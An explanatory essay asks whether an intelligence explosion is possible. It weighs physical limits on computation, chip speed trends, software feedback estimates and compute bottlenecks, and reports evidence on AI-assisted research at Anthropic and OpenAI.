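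A rotating black hole seems to make this possible. The computer stays outside and works forever, while the observer falls in. Before crossing a second horizon inside the black hole, the observer can receive signals from the computer's whole infinite future.

Borsten and Kim (2026) argue in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that quantum effects would prevent it. Black holes slowly evaporate, so someone would have to maintain this one by surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature. The computer would then be exposed to that radiation forever, and eventually a particle with enough energy to destroy it would hit it. The inner horizon is probably deadly too, because theoretical work suggests that energy builds up there without limit.

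Anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a particular kind of curvature, is another Malament-Hogarth spacetime. There too, the computer would be exposed to radiation for an infinite time and eventually burn up. A universe with accelerating expansion also does not have this geometry.

The argument is not a proof. Part of it relies on conjectures about quantum gravity, and Borsten and Kim exclude observers who consist purely of information and could travel as a beam of light. Their bound is also very generous. In empty, flat space, an observer can gain computing time by accelerating away from a computer and coming back younger than someone who stayed with it. Acceleration makes empty space seem warm, so an observer who can survive a temperature T for a time τ can speed up the computer by a factor α of at most

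ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ.

At room temperature, the bound allows a factor of e^(10^14) for each second the observer experiences, so it rules out an infinite factor but very little else. Reaching the bound would require an acceleration of about 7 × 10^22 meters per second squared.

Even if such a trip were possible, it would not produce a speed explosion. The traveler would experience less time while the computer worked, but the computer would not do any more work by any given date on Earth.

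### Would a capped explosion deserve the name?

Chalmers argues that even a process limited by physics would be "similar enough" to a strict singularity to make the name reasonable. Hutter likewise replies that physical limits are so far above the human brain that stopping at them would hardly matter to us.

This reply is convincing for speed. At three million times human speed, the limit for a brain-sized machine, a mind would do a thousand years of thinking in about three hours, and smaller machines could be faster still. The reply is weaker if progress stops with present chip technology. A 207-fold gain would let a mind do a century of thinking in six months, but only if all the extra throughput made it faster. That gain would change the world, but it amounts to fewer than eight doublings, which is modest growth for a singularity.

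It is harder to judge when physical limits would stop an intelligence explosion. Brains are small, slow and limited to about 20 watts, so they are probably not close to the best that matter can do. But a machine with 10^24 times as much computing power is not necessarily 10^24 times as intelligent, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate intelligence from computing power.

A distant limit also doesn't mean that technology will get near it. Light travels more than a million times as fast as an airliner, but airliners are no faster today than they were in the 1960s because of fuel, noise and cost. The physical limits leave room for an enormous explosion, but they are not evidence that either feedback loop is strong enough to produce one.

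## Is there evidence that either feedback loop is running?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as before. That could be the start of an explosion or something much more ordinary. AI can help with research without speeding it up overall if it does tasks that weren't delaying it. AI can also speed research up once, after which progress continues at the new pace. For either argument to hold, each gain has to bring the next one sooner, without people supplying ever more staff, money and computers.

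### Faster chips and more chips

A speed explosion needs computers whose serial speed keeps rising, and that rise slowed sharply about twenty years ago. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles per second in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004. That is about twelve doublings, or one every 2.7 years. By 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at just over six billion, less than one more doubling in twenty years.

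Clock speeds stopped rising quickly because of heat. For decades, smaller transistors had needed lower voltages, so engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. In the mid-2000s, transistors began to leak too much current for the voltage to keep falling. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which raised throughput. Newer processors also do more in each cycle, so serial speed has risen somewhat more than clock speed, but far more slowly than before 2004.

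This counts against Yudkowsky's series, which assumes that the first doubling takes two years. If a mind's speed depended on processor clock speed, AI researchers who started work in 2004 would have needed far longer, because the industry worked on that doubling for over seven times as long as on earlier ones and still didn't complete it. But one slow doubling would only delay a speed explosion if later ones were easier. Engineers had also mostly turned to parallel designs instead of trying to raise clock speeds, so the delay may overstate how hard the doubling was.

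Today's language models depend less on clock speed than this suggests. They write one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Writing speed therefore depends largely on memory bandwidth, which Leitl had complained about in 1996. Splitting the model across more chips lets them read in parallel, so extra throughput provides some serial speed, until the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another.

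Most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from building more hardware. Epoch AI's figures for chip efficiency and power capacity imply that computing in the largest data center grows about 3.2-fold a year, and better chips account for less than a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The growth from added hardware is closer to Solomonoff's growing community than to a speed explosion, although people still pay for the hardware.

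AI has started to contribute to chip design. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. The system found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and the designers confirmed that removing them was safe. However, ordinary design software caught the same waste later in the process, so although AlphaEvolve can find such improvements, this one may not have made the chip any better.

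A software result from the same project comes closer to a complete loop. AlphaEvolve made one of the routines used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it sped up the training of its own successors. But halving the training time would take 69 rounds, each cutting the remaining time by another 1%.

### When does better software feed itself?

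*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by researchers at Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with automated factories. The software loop could run fastest, because a new program doesn't need a new factory.

The central quantity in the software loop is r, the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let C be all the research done so far, and S the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. Then

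S = C^r.

Here r is 1/β, where β is the economists' measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, so the effort factor g is 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the research it can do on the same chips. Progress therefore speeds up when g is below 2, that is, when r is above 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r never changes.

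| r | Effort factor g | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | about 1,500 years | no finite value |
| 1 | 2 | 10 months | no finite value |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

The rows at 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the low, middle and high values of r that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They chose the range partly by judgment, and let r fall as software approached its limits. In their simulations, fully automated research had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. Those odds come mostly from the uncertainty about r, so better measurements could change them a great deal.

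The chip industry's record gives an r of just over 5, so returns to research have been higher for chips than the middle estimate for software. However, each generation of chips takes much longer because it depends on factories.

Measuring r requires the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort, and both are uncertain. Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. One estimate for 2012 to 2023 put the fall at about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least computing, and found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. If cumulative research effort doubled every year, r would be 1.6 for a threefold fall,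 4 for a 16-fold fall, and almost 6 for a 60-fold fall.

But the larger figures measure how few resources developers need to reach a level of capability, often after someone else has reached it. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its models' answers, but an AI at the frontier would have nobody to copy. These calculations also attribute all the progress to researchers, although the computing power available for their experiments was growing too.

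### Would experiments hold the researchers up?

AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works without training a model to test it. If a million artificial researchers shared today's computers, most might spend their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on labor and computing at the start, and labor then grows a thousandfold while computing stays fixed. If σ is 2.58, research output rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, output can't double however many researchers are added, and if σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all.

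In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how the balance between computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Counting all research computing alike gave 2.58, meaning that labor could largely replace computing. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models the computing could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, because those models had grown so quickly. With so little data, the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

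### How much of the research can AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, finish the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to give the agents.

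Success rates varied widely around these averages. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models. The low rate matters for a speed explosion because better serving code is one of the few ways an AI can make itself think faster without waiting for new chips.

People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said one of his own ideas worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages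 of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work from August and took some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argued that, under standard economic assumptions, merging eight times as much code still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

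Amdahl's law shows why the figures can differ so much. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become only 1.8 times as fast. The team's progress might speed up even less if the team was waiting for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering, but only about 1.15 times for AI progress as a whole.

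Two tests of the same skill, making a training program run faster, gave very different results. Tom's Hardware reports that in Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Each 1% gain took people roughly $2,500 worth of work, so even the best models did no better than people would with the same budget.

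The two tests used different models and different code, so their results don't contradict each other. But the speedrun more closely resembles a feedback loop after a few rounds, when somebody has already found the easy improvements.

### Has research sped up?

The strongest evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not have been surprised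 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about two-thirds faster. The staff's estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said the latest internal model made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

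There are good reasons for caution about the doubling itself. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine most of the best evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

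Including unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because it was a larger model, in which case the faster pace might not last.

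OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its own version of the index, scores have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year for the best public models since September 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two figures cover different models and periods.

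Epoch AI's data also show an earlier acceleration that didn't need automated researchers. The rate of 14 points a year began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that three of four measures of capability sped up at around that time, as developers gave models more computing power to reason with and trained them more heavily by trial and error. Because one good idea can more than double the pace of progress, a doubling is not by itself a sign of feedback.

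Pretraining has sped up as well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well the company's models predict the next token in its own code. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. The score then barely moved until late 2025, but in 2026 it dropped below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

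Pachocki attributes most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

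### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its latest view. These findings are relevant to whether compute is a bottleneck, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle, but only for the coming year and for a company that keeps adding computers.

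Mowshowitz reads the report as a sign that AI may be less than a year from doing all of its own research. Pachocki expects that AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. His reason is that pretraining researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He acknowledges that pretraining depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' data. Forecasts of an imminent explosion often extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete on benchmarks. Naam argues that real research is messier than benchmarks, and that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. This is a good objection to the forecast dates, but it doesn't show that the loop is too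 weak to sustain itself, because an explosion can start slowly.

Much of the recent growth in AI research labor came from spending. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for another year, daily use by the median researcher would reach about $780,000. Agents might eventually pay for their own expansion by making AI cheaper to run, but a company can produce the same rise in activity without that feedback by giving its researchers more computing.

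If a self-sustaining loop like the four-year series doubled the pace of progress over one year, the pace would double again in the next six months and again in the three months after that. A one-time boost from AI's help would instead leave the pace at its new level. Anthropic's figures compare one year with the period before it, which is too short a record to distinguish a loop from a one-time boost. Anthropic also did not hold its staff and computing fixed over that time.
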